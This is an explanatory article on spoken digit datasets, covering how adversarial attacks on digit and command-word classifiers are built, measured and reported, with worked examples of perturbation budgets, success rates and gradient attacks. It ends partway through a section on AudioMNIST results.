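# Spoken digit classification as a test of adversarial robustness in speech models

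## Spoken digit recognition and why it is used to test robustness

Spoken digit recognition is the task of identifying which digit, zero to nine, a person says in a short recording. A spoken digit classifier has a closed vocabulary, meaning it must give one of ten answers whatever sound it receives. Texas Instruments recorded a large set of spoken digits for work on the task as early as 1982. More recently, security researchers have used the task to test robustness. They make deliberate changes to a recording, too small to mislead a human listener, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. A model is robust if its answers stay the same under such changes.

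Papers often conflate digit classifiers with two other kinds of system. A command-word classifier picks from a short fixed list such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Engineers call this keyword spotting, and phones use it continuously to detect a phrase like "Hey Siri". A full automatic speech recognition (ASR) system transcribes speech of any length. *Creating Simple Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition Deep Neural Networks* (Redden, Bernard and Straub) discusses speech recognition and voice commands, but all its experiments use the ten digits. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase "realistic speech recognition systems" for one digit classifier and one classifier of single words. The main question about this line of research is whether results on ten digits carry over to systems that transcribe whole sentences.

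### From a waveform to one of ten labels

If someone says "seven" for half a second into a microphone that takes 8,000 samples a second, the recording is a list of 4,000 numbers, called the waveform. Many classifiers work on a smaller table of features, which a front end computes from the waveform using ordinary signal processing. Ryou and colleagues describe the steps for a classifier they trained on a public collection of spoken digits. With their settings, "seven" goes through the following steps.

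The front end cuts the waveform into frames of 256 samples, or 32 milliseconds, and starts a new frame every 200 samples, so neighbouring frames overlap slightly. Half a second gives 19 frames. Within each frame, the front end subtracts from every sample a fixed fraction, commonly 0.97, of the sample before it. This step, called pre-emphasis, offsets the fact that speech has more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. The front end then multiplies the frame by a Hamming window, a bell-shaped curve that fades out both ends, because an abrupt cut would distort the frame's spectrum.

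The front end then applies a fast Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in the frame, and squares the result to get energy. In "seven", the opening "s" shows up as energy near the top of the frequency range, and the vowels show up lower down. Each of ten triangular filters then adds up the energy around one frequency. The filters' centres follow the mel scale, so they are closer together at low frequencies than at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing. Finally, the front end takes the logarithm of each sum. These steps reduce the 4,000 samples to a table with 19 rows and 10 columns.

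The whole chain can be written as X = log((S·M₁)²·M₂), where X contains the features and S is a matrix with one frame per row. M₁ combines the pre-emphasis, the window and the Fourier transform, M₂ contains the filters, and the square and the logarithm apply to each entry separately. The formula has a derivative nearly everywhere, and attackers who know the formula use that derivative to work out how a change to a single sample of sound shifts every feature.

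The classifier is a small neural network. A layer of 40 units takes in each row of the table. Two LSTM (long short-term memory) layers of 32 units each then process the rows in order, carrying information from one row to the next. The network outputs a score for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest score.

Studies use different front ends. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) presents two digit classifiers. One converts the recording into a 227-by-227 spectrogram, a picture of energy over time and frequency, and classifies it with a version of AlexNet, a network designed for photographs. The other, AudioNet, has no front end and takes 8,000 raw samples as input. Redden and colleagues used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a more compact summary of the mel energies.

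### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

An attacker can alter the recording of "seven" by adding a small chosen number to each of its 4,000 samples. These added numbers are the perturbation. If a listener still hears "seven" but the classifier now answers "one", the altered recording is an adversarial example. The perturbation must be limited, or the attacker could simply paste in another word. Ryou and colleagues let the attacker raise or lower each sample by at most a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if a perturbation within this budget makes any other digit score higher than "seven".

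How much a change to a recording lowers accuracy depends heavily on which samples are changed. Becker and colleagues, who were studying how their networks classify recordings, not attacks, calculated which samples contributed most to AudioNet's answer and set those to zero. Doing this to 1% of the signal cut digit accuracy from 92.5% to 77%. Accuracy fell to 85% when they zeroed the loudest samples instead, and stayed at 92% when they chose samples at random. Setting a loud sample to zero is a large change, so these are not adversarial examples under a tight limit on the size of the change. Still, someone who can find the samples that matter can lower accuracy much more than random noise would.

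How an attacker finds adversarial changes to a recording depends on what they can see of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including the front end and the network's weights (the numbers set by training). They can calculate whether raising or lowering each of the 4,000 samples slightly would reduce the score of "seven" relative to the other digits, adjust all the samples at once, and repeat. A black-box attacker submits altered recordings, sees only the answer or perhaps the ten scores, and keeps the changes that seem to help.

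Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack on a recording of "seven" succeeds if the model outputs any of the nine other digits. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong digit that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "two". Either kind of attack can be white-box or black-box.

### The digit datasets

Most of the evidence rests on four collections of recordings, none of which its makers designed for security research.

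For TIDIGITS, the oldest of these corpora, Texas Instruments recorded 326 men, women and children in a sound booth between June and September 1982, choosing the adults to cover 21 dialect regions of the United States (Leonard and Doddington, *A Speaker-Independent Connected-Digit Database*). Each person spoke 22 single digits and 55 strings of two to seven digits. The vocabulary has eleven words because Americans say both "zero" and "oh", so a ten-label classifier must drop "oh" or merge it with "zero". The corpus is about 13 hours long, according to Leonard and Doddington's catalogue entry, *TIDIGITS* (1993).

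The documentation of the *Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD)* describes an open collection that grows as people contribute. Its recordings have almost no silence at either end. Because the dataset grows, two studies that use FSDD may not have used the same data. The current version has six speakers and 3,000 recordings, while the version supplied by TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has five speakers and 2,500 recordings. Dataget, a smaller data-loading library, lists 2,000 recordings.

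Becker and colleagues made AudioMNIST for their study of how neural networks classify audio. They recorded 60 people, 48 of them men, in quiet offices, and each person said every digit 50 times.

Google's Speech Commands is a set of spoken command words that includes the digits. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, explains that he wanted realistic sound, so volunteers recorded themselves through a web page on whatever phone or laptop they had. A program then extracted the loudest second of each recording. One paid worker per clip typed the word they heard, and the clip was dropped if it didn't match the intended word. Warden included the digits partly to allow comparison with TIDIGITS, which he had used in his first experiments but is available only under a commercial licence. By his counts, 38,908 of the 105,829 clips are digits. A study "on Speech Commands" may use the digits, the ten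 commands, or all 35 words.

| Dataset | Digit recordings | Speakers | Sampling rate | Division into training and test data | Same speakers in both? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDIGITS | about 25,100 strings, about 7,200 of them single digits | 326 | 20 kHz | two halves of 163 speakers | no | Leonard and Doddington |
| Free Spoken Digit Dataset | 3,000 | 6 | 8 kHz | recordings 0–4 of each digit and speaker for testing, 5–49 for training | yes, all six | *Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD)* |
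| AudioMNIST | 30,000 | 60 | 48 kHz | five groups of 12 speakers, which take turns as test set | no | Becker and colleagues |
| Speech Commands, digit words | 38,908 | 2,618 for all 35 words | 16 kHz | published file lists, computed from file names | not stated | Warden |

*Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) divides the clips of all 35 words into 84,843 for training, 9,981 for tuning and 11,005 for testing. Warden assigns clips by a hash, a fixed calculation on the file name, so that each clip stays in the same set when the collection grows. He does not explicitly say that all clips from one speaker stay together. Wolfram Data Repository's *Spoken Digit Commands* has 10,000 training and 1,000 test recordings of digits from the first version of Speech Commands. These recordings come from 997 speakers,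 none of whom appears in both sets.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test recordings that a model classifies correctly. It can overstate how well the model recognizes digits from new speakers if the same people appear in the training and test sets, because the model can rely on features of voices it trained on. For this reason, Dataget advises users of the Free Spoken Digit Dataset to split the data by speaker.

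On AudioMNIST, as expected, reported accuracy was lower in the studies that kept training and test speakers apart. Becker and colleagues, who did so, reached 95.8% with a spectrogram network and 92.5% with a waveform network, and Redden and colleagues, who held out ten speakers, reached 96.8%. *Attacks on the neural network and defense methods* (Korenev, Belokrylov and colleagues, 2024) divided the recordings 80/12/8 without mentioning speaker separation and reported 99% after only five passes through the data. Because the studies used different networks and front ends, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from familiar voices. The choice of test speakers alone also changes accuracy, which had a standard deviation across Becker's five groups of 1.5 points for one network and 2.0 for the other. Even with only six voices in the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, a small network tested by Ryou and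 colleagues reached just 83.6%.

### Why researchers choose digits

The most obvious reason to use spoken digits is that the datasets are small, so experiments run quickly. Speed matters because an attack may need hundreds of trial changes for each recording, and a study of tampered training data has to train a new model for every condition it compares. Redden and colleagues trained their network in a few hours on what they call a modest desktop computer. AudioMNIST holds about 9.5 hours of sound, compared with 1,000 hours in LibriSpeech, a collection of read English that researchers use for full speech recognisers. The TensorFlow copy of the Free Spoken Digit Dataset is an 11-megabyte download.

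Ready-made software further reduces the work involved. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes a worked spoken digit example with a trained AudioMNIST network, adapted from AudioNet, and a white-box attack that turns a "one" into a "nine" with almost no audible difference. Such tools do not suit every model. When Korenev and colleagues tried the toolbox's defences on their own AudioMNIST network, the defences either produced errors or restored little accuracy. They attributed this to the toolbox's design, which they said favours TensorFlow and Keras. However, the toolbox's own digit example runs on PyTorch, so their set-up may have been part of the problem.

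A fixed input length also helps. Becker and colleagues downsampled every recording to 8,000 samples a second and padded it with zeros to 8,000 samples, placing the word at a random position. Speech Commands clips last one second or slightly less. When all inputs are the same size, perturbations are too, so a researcher can process recordings in batches or try one perturbation on many of them. Recordings in the Free Spoken Digit Dataset vary in length, which makes them harder to handle, according to the documentation for TorchFSDD, a loader for the dataset. This is one reason to use networks that process recordings frame by frame. Padding also lets an attacker alter the silence around the word as well as the word itself, unless the rules forbid it.

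Mistakes are also easy to identify in spoken digit recognition. If the speaker said "seven" and the model answers "one", the model is wrong, and nobody has to judge how bad the error is. People almost always agree on which digits they hear. Leonard and Doddington had three listeners type out each of 25,102 recordings, with a bonus for perfect work and a deduction for each mistake. Although the listeners heard versions that a computer had rebuilt from a compressed description, they made at most 79 errors of perception, about one for every thousand times that a listener heard a recording. The majority answer was wrong on 8 recordings.

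This agreement holds for clean speech in a booth. Once an attacker has altered a recording, people may no longer hear the digit, so someone has to check. Redden and colleagues added random noise to AudioMNIST and judged that people might be unable to understand some of the results. If a model misclassifies such a recording, the error proves little about the model.

Digit classifiers can also be small enough for their robustness to be proved mathematically. A proof covers every perturbation within the budget, while testing covers only the attacks that were tried. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact methods take a lot of computation and scale badly, so recent work encloses the network's behaviour in simpler shapes and accepts some loss of precision. Even then, an LSTM unit multiplies curved functions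 of its inputs three times per frame, and a proof has to bound each product from above and below. The digit classifier of Ryou and colleagues has 64 such units and an average of 14.7 frames per recording, which makes about 2,800 products for one spoken digit. The count grows in proportion to the length of the recording and the width of the network.

The last reason for using spoken digits is their similarity to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that served for years as the first test of new ideas in computer vision. Becker and colleagues named AudioMNIST after it and offered their dataset as a simple sandbox for new models and methods of interpretation. TensorFlow introduces the Free Spoken Digit Dataset as "Think MNIST for audio." The analogy is a reason to expect spoken digits to be convenient to work with, but it is not evidence about whether results will generalise.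 MNIST itself has a poor record of this, since several defences that looked strong on it later failed against better attacks.

### Differences from full speech recognition

A digit classifier gives one label per recording, so the only error it can make is to replace one digit with another. A full speech recogniser gives a sequence of words and must also determine how many there are, which allows other kinds of error. When Leonard and Doddington tested human listeners, mostly on strings of digits, 49 of the 79 errors were replacements. In the other 30, the listeners left out a digit, typed one that nobody had spoken, or swapped two.

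Digit classification and full speech recognition differ even more in their range of possible outputs. A targeted attack on a recording of "seven" has nine possible targets. A string of seven digits has ten million possible transcriptions, and a full recogniser is not limited to digits, so an attacker could target any sentence.

Digit recordings are also trimmed to one word each, while speech in use is continuous. Warden tested a command-word classifier, with labels for ten commands, "unknown word" and "silence", on both kinds of audio. It classified 88.2% of separate clips correctly. On a ten-minute stream, without information about when words began or ended, it detected 49% of the words and named 46% correctly. The two scores measure different things, and neither test involved an attacker, but the drop gives a rough idea of how much trimming simplifies the task. Warden adds that most of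 the audio a keyword spotter receives in use is silence or background noise, and that most of the speech it picks up is unrelated to it. A ten-label digit classifier has no label for any of these inputs.

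## How attack and defence results are measured and reported

Most studies of attacks on classifiers report either the attack success rate or robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked recordings on which the attack achieves its aim. Robust accuracy is the share of all test recordings that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The same experiment can produce very different values for the two measures.

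Suppose a digit classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clips right. An attacker alters those 950 clips, within the budget, and the classifier now gets 760 of them wrong. The attack success rate is 760 out of 950, or 80%. The classifier still gets 190 clips right, so its robust accuracy is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. The 50 clips it got wrong from the start lower its robust accuracy but are not counted in the success rate.

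For an untargeted attack counted this way, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), here 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. A model can therefore do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. If a second classifier has a clean accuracy of 70% and the attack succeeds on 75% of the clips it classifies correctly, the attack's success rate is lower than the 80% against the first model, but the second model's robust accuracy is also lower, at 17.5%.

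Papers also differ in which clips they count. Dividing the 760 successes by all 1,000 clips gives 76%, and also counting the 50 clips the model misclassified before the attack as successes gives 81%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers count a success only if the model classified the original input correctly, while some count any change of answer. Under the looser rule, an attack that corrects the model's answer counts as a success, for example if it changes the answer from "one" to "seven" on a recording of "seven".

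Ryou and colleagues' digit classifier had a clean accuracy of 83.6%, and they tested only the first 100 clips that it got right. A result of 70% on such clips therefore corresponds to about 59% of all clips.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack, since a stronger one might flip more clips. It is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy, which is proved, is a lower limit. When a study runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a clip as robust only if none of them flips it. If one attack flips 60 clips out of 100 and another flips 55, the stronger attack alone leaves 40 correct. Together they could leave none, if each flips the clips the other misses.

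Some attacks set no limit on the size of the perturbation and search for the smallest one that works. Their success rate should always be 100%, since the attacker could replace the spoken word with a different one. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median perturbation size instead.

### Targeted attacks and the number of labels

Targeted and untargeted success rates are not comparable, even on the same model and clips. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that papers tend to report whichever result makes the stronger claim. Attack papers report targeted results because an attacker who can force a chosen answer can also force some wrong answer. Defence papers report untargeted results, since a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

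Targeted and untargeted success rates cannot be converted into each other. Suppose a targeted attack succeeds 30% of the time when the target is a random wrong digit, so that an average of 2.7 of the nine possible targets work per clip. If all nine work on 30% of the clips and none work on the rest, the untargeted rate is also 30%. If at least one works on every clip, the untargeted rate is 100%.

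In practice, a single untargeted attack can be less effective than a series of targeted ones. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct answer, while targeted attacks raise the score of another answer, and these are not exact opposites. A careful test on digits can therefore try all nine wrong digits as targets for each clip and count the attack as successful if any of them works.

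The number of labels also affects the results. If a perturbation only makes a ten-digit classifier answer at random, the classifier is still right 10% of the time and gives any chosen wrong digit 10% of the time. For a command-word classifier with 35 labels, both figures are about 3%. A robust accuracy of 10% on digits is therefore no better than guessing, and a strong attack can push accuracy to zero. The 35-label classifier also has more wrong answers that might score higher than the right one, 34 instead of nine.

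One wrong word in a long transcript would count as a successful untargeted attack on a full speech recogniser, so researchers use word error rate instead. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a set of robustness tests for such recognisers, subtracts the error rate on clean speech from the error rate on altered speech. The result is a percentage, like the attack success rate for a digit classifier, but it measures the increase in word errors rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

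### How large a perturbation is

The simplest measure of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one sample. In 16-bit audio, each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, so papers can state the limit on this change as a whole number, for example 255.

Papers often convert this to decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a factor of ten in amplitude is 20 dB. Ryou and colleagues define the loudness of a signal s by its largest sample:

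dB(s) = max over i of 20·log₁₀|sᵢ|

The loudness of a perturbation δ relative to the clip s is dB(δ) − dB(s). It is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the clip, and a perturbation at −40 dB is quieter than one at −30 dB.

The decibel value of a 255-step perturbation budget depends on the reference level. Relative to full scale, the largest value the format allows, it is 20·log₁₀(255/32,768), or about −42 dB. Relative to a clip that peaks at 10,000, it is 20·log₁₀(255/10,000), or about −32 dB, and for a quiet clip that peaks at 1,000, it is about −12 dB. A fixed budget in steps therefore allows relatively louder perturbations on quiet recordings, which matters for a collection like Speech Commands, where volunteers used their own phones and laptops.

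Both of these measures use only the largest change. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares total energy:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(Σsᵢ² / Σδᵢ²)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter perturbation. Suppose a clip peaks at 10,000 and has a root-mean-square level (a kind of average loudness) of 1,500. If the attacker changes every sample by 255, the SNR is about 15 dB. If they change only one sample in a hundred by 255, it is about 35 dB. The relative loudness is −32 dB in both cases.

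Padding also affects SNR. If a word fills half the clip and the rest is silence, a perturbation spread evenly over the whole clip has twice the energy of one confined to the word, so the SNR is 3 dB lower. The relative loudness stays the same, although a listener may notice faint noise more easily in silence than under speech.

Shah and colleagues set their attack budgets as SNRs of 10 to 40 dB. At 10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's energy, and at 40 dB it has a ten-thousandth. An SNR budget has to be a minimum, because a lower SNR means a louder perturbation, but their formula writes it as a maximum.

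Perturbations described as "small" vary widely in size. Ryou and colleagues studied digit perturbations with a relative loudness of −90 to −70 dB. For a clip that peaks at 10,000, that range allows changes of about 0.3 to 3 steps. A budget of 255 steps is 80 to 800 times larger.

### Budgets without a unit

In the spoken digit example in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the attack that turns a "one" into a "nine" has a budget of epsilon = 0.2, with no unit. This can mislead readers, because how large a change 0.2 allows depends on how the code stores sound. Many audio programs scale samples to lie between −1 and 1, but others keep the original whole-number range.

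The example uses the whole-number range. With the audio library version it requires, its loading function returns samples on the 16-bit scale, and its code sets the toolbox's valid range to −2¹⁵ through 2¹⁵ − 1. The budget is therefore a fifth of one step, or about −104 dB against full scale. For a clip that peaks at 10,000, the relative loudness is about −94 dB.

On a scale of −1 to 1, the same 0.2 would be about −14 dB relative to full scale, or 6,554 steps. In the clip that peaks at 10,000, the perturbation would be less than 4 dB below the speech, and anyone could hear it. The two interpretations of 0.2 differ by a factor of 32,768. Someone who copied the value into code that uses the −1 to 1 scale could report a very successful attack and mistakenly describe the budget as the same.

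With a budget this small, the perturbation may also be lost when the clip is saved as an ordinary 16-bit sound file, which stores only whole numbers. If the original samples are whole numbers, rounding removes every change smaller than 0.5, and the attack disappears. The result is less clear in the toolbox example, because the code first converts the recordings from 48,000 to 8,000 samples a second, which leaves fractional values. A change of 0.2 would then move roughly one sample in five to a different whole number. In the silent padding, where the samples are exactly zero, rounding would remove the perturbation completely. The saved file would therefore contain a different perturbation from the one that fooled the model. The example passes the altered samples straight to the model, so it does not test whether the attack would work from a file.

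### Perceptual scores

None of these measures of size directly shows what a person hears. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency and time, an effect called auditory masking. The same added energy may be inaudible under a vowel but obvious in the pause after it.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of limiting a perturbation. The attacks targeted speech denoisers, which remove background noise from recordings, not digit classifiers or speech recognisers. Two of the limits capped the perturbation's size without accounting for hearing. Another was based on masking, including the ear's reduced sensitivity for up to 20 milliseconds before a loud sound and 100 milliseconds after it. The researchers tuned the limits so that the attacks did about equal damage. Under the size limits, the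 perturbations had energy at frequencies and moments where people hear it easily. The comparison used one speech sample and one denoiser, and the researchers invite readers to judge the sound themselves, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

Perceptual scores estimate how people would judge a sound. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) uses a model of hearing to compare an altered recording with the original and score its quality. Unlike a single decibel figure, the score takes into account which frequencies and moments the perturbation affects. However, PESQ was designed for telephone networks and speech compression, and a half-second digit contains little speech for it to assess. It also requires a licence, and Schwarzer and colleagues left it out because the owners did not grant them one.

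They used other scores instead, including STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility), which estimates how much of the speech a listener would understand. Their results show three ways in which such scores can fail:

- A score can miss audible damage. When the researchers loosened their masking limit, they heard crackling in the attacked recordings, but most of the scores showed no significant difference in quality.
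- A score may be reliable in only one direction. Low STOI went with unintelligible speech. But when they tried to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence, some outputs scored above 0.5 against that sentence, on a scale from −1 to 1, although a listener could make out at most a faint robotic trace of it.
- An attack can exploit the score. When they used scores based on neural networks as the attack's objective, the attack produced noise that fooled the scoring network and did not reliably damage the speech.

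A study that limits its attack with a perceptual score needs other evidence that people cannot hear the perturbation. The most direct evidence is a listening test.

### Listening tests

A listening test can check whether people still hear the right word or whether they can tell the altered recording from the original. An attack can pass the first test and fail the second. If listeners notice a hiss but still hear "seven", a model that answers "one" has made an error, though the attack is not imperceptible.

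Schwarzer and colleagues tested both with 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory. In the transcription test, each participant typed the words they heard in 18 five-second clips. Six were attacked recordings without denoising, six were denoised unattacked recordings, and six were denoised attacked recordings. Each clip appeared in only one group, so that participants would not recognise a sentence they had already heard in a clearer form. The team chose clips with common words and told participants to leave the box blank if they heard no intelligible speech.

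People understood the attacked recordings and the normal outputs reasonably well, but they understood almost nothing in the outputs from attacked recordings. Their word accuracy on those outputs was at least 46 percentage points lower than on either of the other two sets, at 95% confidence.

The same people then took an ABX test, in which a listener hears two versions of a recording, A and B, and then has to say which of them a third clip, X, is a copy of. Someone who hears no difference is right half the time. Each person judged 12 pairs of attacked and unattacked clips, plus two pairs with an obvious perturbation to check that they were paying attention.

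On average, listeners were right 59% of the time, as expected if they heard a difference in 18% of the trials and guessed in the rest. The researchers concluded that this was not significantly above chance, since the lower end of their one-sided 95% interval was 47.8%, but they acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference. The 180 judgements are not independent, because some people hear better than others and some clips are easier than others, so the researchers were right to resample both people and clips when they calculated the interval. Treating the judgements as independent would have made 59% clearly above chance. Even so, 15 people and 12 pairs are too few to show that the perturbation is inaudible.

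The same design would work for digits with a few changes. Listeners should choose from the ten digits or "cannot tell", because a random guess among ten digits is right 10% of the time. They should hear each altered clip before its original, or not hear the original at all. The test also needs unaltered clips, to measure how often listeners mishear unaltered speech, and clips with random noise of the same size, to check whether the attack's noise is harder to hear than random noise. Headphones and volume also matter, and Schwarzer and colleagues recommended headphones but did not enforce their use.

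### Sampling error

Attacks take time, so many studies test only a hundred clips or so. If an attack succeeds on 72 clips out of 100, the usual approximate 95% interval for the true rate p is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.72 ± 0.088

or 63% to 81%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%, gives 62.5% to 79.9%. With 1,000 clips and the same rate, the margin would shrink from about 9 points to 3. Even if an attack succeeds on all 100 clips, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

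Differences between two attacks are even less certain. If one attack succeeds on 72 of 100 clips and another on 80 of a different 100, the difference is 8 points, plus or minus about 12. It is better to run both attacks on the same clips and look at those on which only one succeeded, so that neither attack is tested on a harder sample.

These formulas assume that the clips are an independent random sample, which digit datasets often do not provide. A test set of 300 recordings from the six speakers of the Free Spoken Digit Dataset still covers only six voices. To estimate how an attack would do on new speakers, researchers should resample whole speakers when calculating the interval, though six is very few for this. Taking the first 100 clips in a list can also skew the results if the list is sorted by digit or speaker. The interval accounts only for the choice of clips, not for a weak attack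 or for differences between training runs of the same network.

### What a report should state

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences, based on mistakes they had seen, mostly in image research. They warn that an evaluation can satisfy every item and still be wrong. Much of the list applies to audio, but audio studies also need to state the scale of the samples and whether the attack works from a saved file.

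The number of attack steps matters because white-box attacks usually improve a perturbation gradually. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps; if the success rate rises, the first attack stopped too early. They also suggest restarting the search from random points within the perturbation budget, and say that ten or more work well. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries for each input.

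Reporting accuracy at several budgets is more useful than reporting it at one, partly because it exposes broken attacks. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. At a relative loudness of 0 dB, the perturbation can be as large as the clip's own peak, so the attacker can cancel the word and leave silence. Every clip then sounds the same, and if all ten digits are equally common, accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If a study reports 40% at that budget, its attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

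The table applies these requirements to the toolbox's digit example, which is a tutorial and is not presented as a measurement of robustness. It is still a convenient illustration of the questions a reader would need to ask.

| What to state | Why it matters | In the toolbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, data split and test speakers | familiar voices can raise clean accuracy | AudioMNIST; test clips from speakers 49 to 60 |
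| Attacker's access | white-box attackers have more information | white-box |
| Aim, number of labels and clips counted | these change what a success rate means | untargeted; ten digits; three clips, all correct before the attack |
| Budget, unit and sample scale | the same number can mean very different sounds | 0.2 or 0.5, without a unit |
| Steps, step size and restarts | a short search can miss adversarial examples | left at the toolbox's default settings in the three basic attacks |
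| Accuracy at several budgets | a single budget can hide a broken attack | not measured |
| Whether the clip was saved and reloaded | rounding can change or remove the perturbation | not tested |

Differences between published percentages mean little without these details. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini criticises claims that one defence is "80 percentage points more effective" than another. He calls such claims the most common comparison in the literature, and likens them to ranking two image classifiers by their scores on different datasets.

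Publishing the code and the trained model helps readers find details that the paper leaves out. Carlini and colleagues mention a group that re-examined defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

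## Experiments that attack a trained digit or command-word classifier

In the simplest robustness experiments, researchers alter the recordings they give a trained classifier and leave its weights unchanged. White-box attackers usually work from the gradient, a list of derivatives that shows how fast the model's error grows as each sample in the recording increases. They compute it with backpropagation, which networks use in training to work backwards from the error to the weights, by continuing the calculation back to the input. This takes about as much computation as one training step.

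### Three gradient attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images in 2014. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability for recording x. The attacker computes the gradient of J, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every sample by the full budget ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

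For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about Σgᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to sample i. If no sample may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which raises the loss by about ε·Σ|gᵢ|. If all 4,000 derivatives for a recording of "seven" have the same size g, this attack raises the loss by about 4,000·εg. Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by only about √4,000·εg, or 63·εg, because most of the changes cancel out, and it may lower the loss.

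This calculation is accurate only for small changes. After a larger move the gradient is different, and some samples are now moving in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

If a sample has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 100 and α = 10, a sample that starts at 2,000 moves by 10 per step and stays between 1,900 and 2,100. The basic iterative method (BIM) runs this procedure from the original recording, while PGD can also start from a random point within the budget. FGSM is the same procedure with a single step, as *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021) explains for speech. To make any of these attacks targeted, the attacker replaces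 y with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017, usually called C&W, has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works by minimising

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Here t is the target label and Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for label i. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) give f as an example of the attack's objective. Suppose a recording of "seven" scores 6 for "seven", 4 for "one" and less for the other digits, and the attacker wants the answer "one". Then f is 2, and it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, raising the score of "one" any further does not reduce f. With κ = 5, the search continues until "one" leads by 5 points, which takes a larger perturbation but makes the wrong answer more secure. The constant c sets the weight of success relative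 to quietness. If c is too small, the search can settle on a very quiet perturbation that leaves the answer unchanged.

### How the gradient passes through the front end

Backpropagation through the network alone gives derivatives for the features. An attacker who wants to change the sound has to continue the calculation back through the front end. For the front end of Ryou and colleagues, X = log((S·M₁)²·M₂), this takes only a few more operations. Let G be the table of derivatives with respect to the 19-by-10 feature table. Write Y = S·M₁ for the output of the Fourier transform, with real and imaginary parts in separate columns, and P = Y²·M₂ for the energy in each mel band. The chain rule gives

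∂J/∂S = (2Y ∘ ((G/P)·M₂ᵀ))·M₁ᵀ

where ∘ and / multiply and divide entry by entry. From the inside out, the formula reverses the logarithm, the mel filters, the square and the Fourier transform. The result has one row per frame. Because neighbouring frames overlap by 56 samples, the attacker adds the two derivatives for each shared sample.

Dividing by P makes the features very sensitive in quiet parts of the recording. A change too small to matter during a loud vowel can greatly shift the logarithm in a band with almost no energy. In complete silence, P is zero and the derivative does not exist, so programs usually add a small constant before taking the logarithm.

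The same approach works for other fixed front ends. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a speaker recognition system whose log-mel front end has no trainable parts. Because this front end is differentiable, the researchers could compute perturbations of the waveform directly.

### Results on AudioMNIST

Several papers report attacks on AudioMNIST classifiers, but missing budgets make their results hard to interpret.

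| Study | Attack | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korenev and colleagues | FGSM | 0.95, no unit | 99% | 17% |
| Korenev and colleagues | PGD | 0.95, no unit | 99% | 0% |
| Korenev and colleagues | C&W | no fixed limit | 99% | 36% |
| Redden and colleagues | random white noise | not stated | 96.8% | 75.0% |
| Redden and colleagues | second digit mixed in | 10–50% of the second digit's amplitude | all ten chosen recordings correct | 73.8% |
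| *From Pixels to Trajectory* | six white-box attacks | 0.00005 for three of them, no unit | 95.4% | not reported |

Korenev and colleagues attacked a network with four convolutional layers that classifies 64-band mel-spectrograms. They raised the FGSM and PGD budgets from 0.05 towards 1 in steps of 0.05, and both attacks did the most damage at 0.95. They describe the data as a set of spectrograms and mention no conversion back to sound, so the attacks apparently changed the spectrograms and not the recordings.

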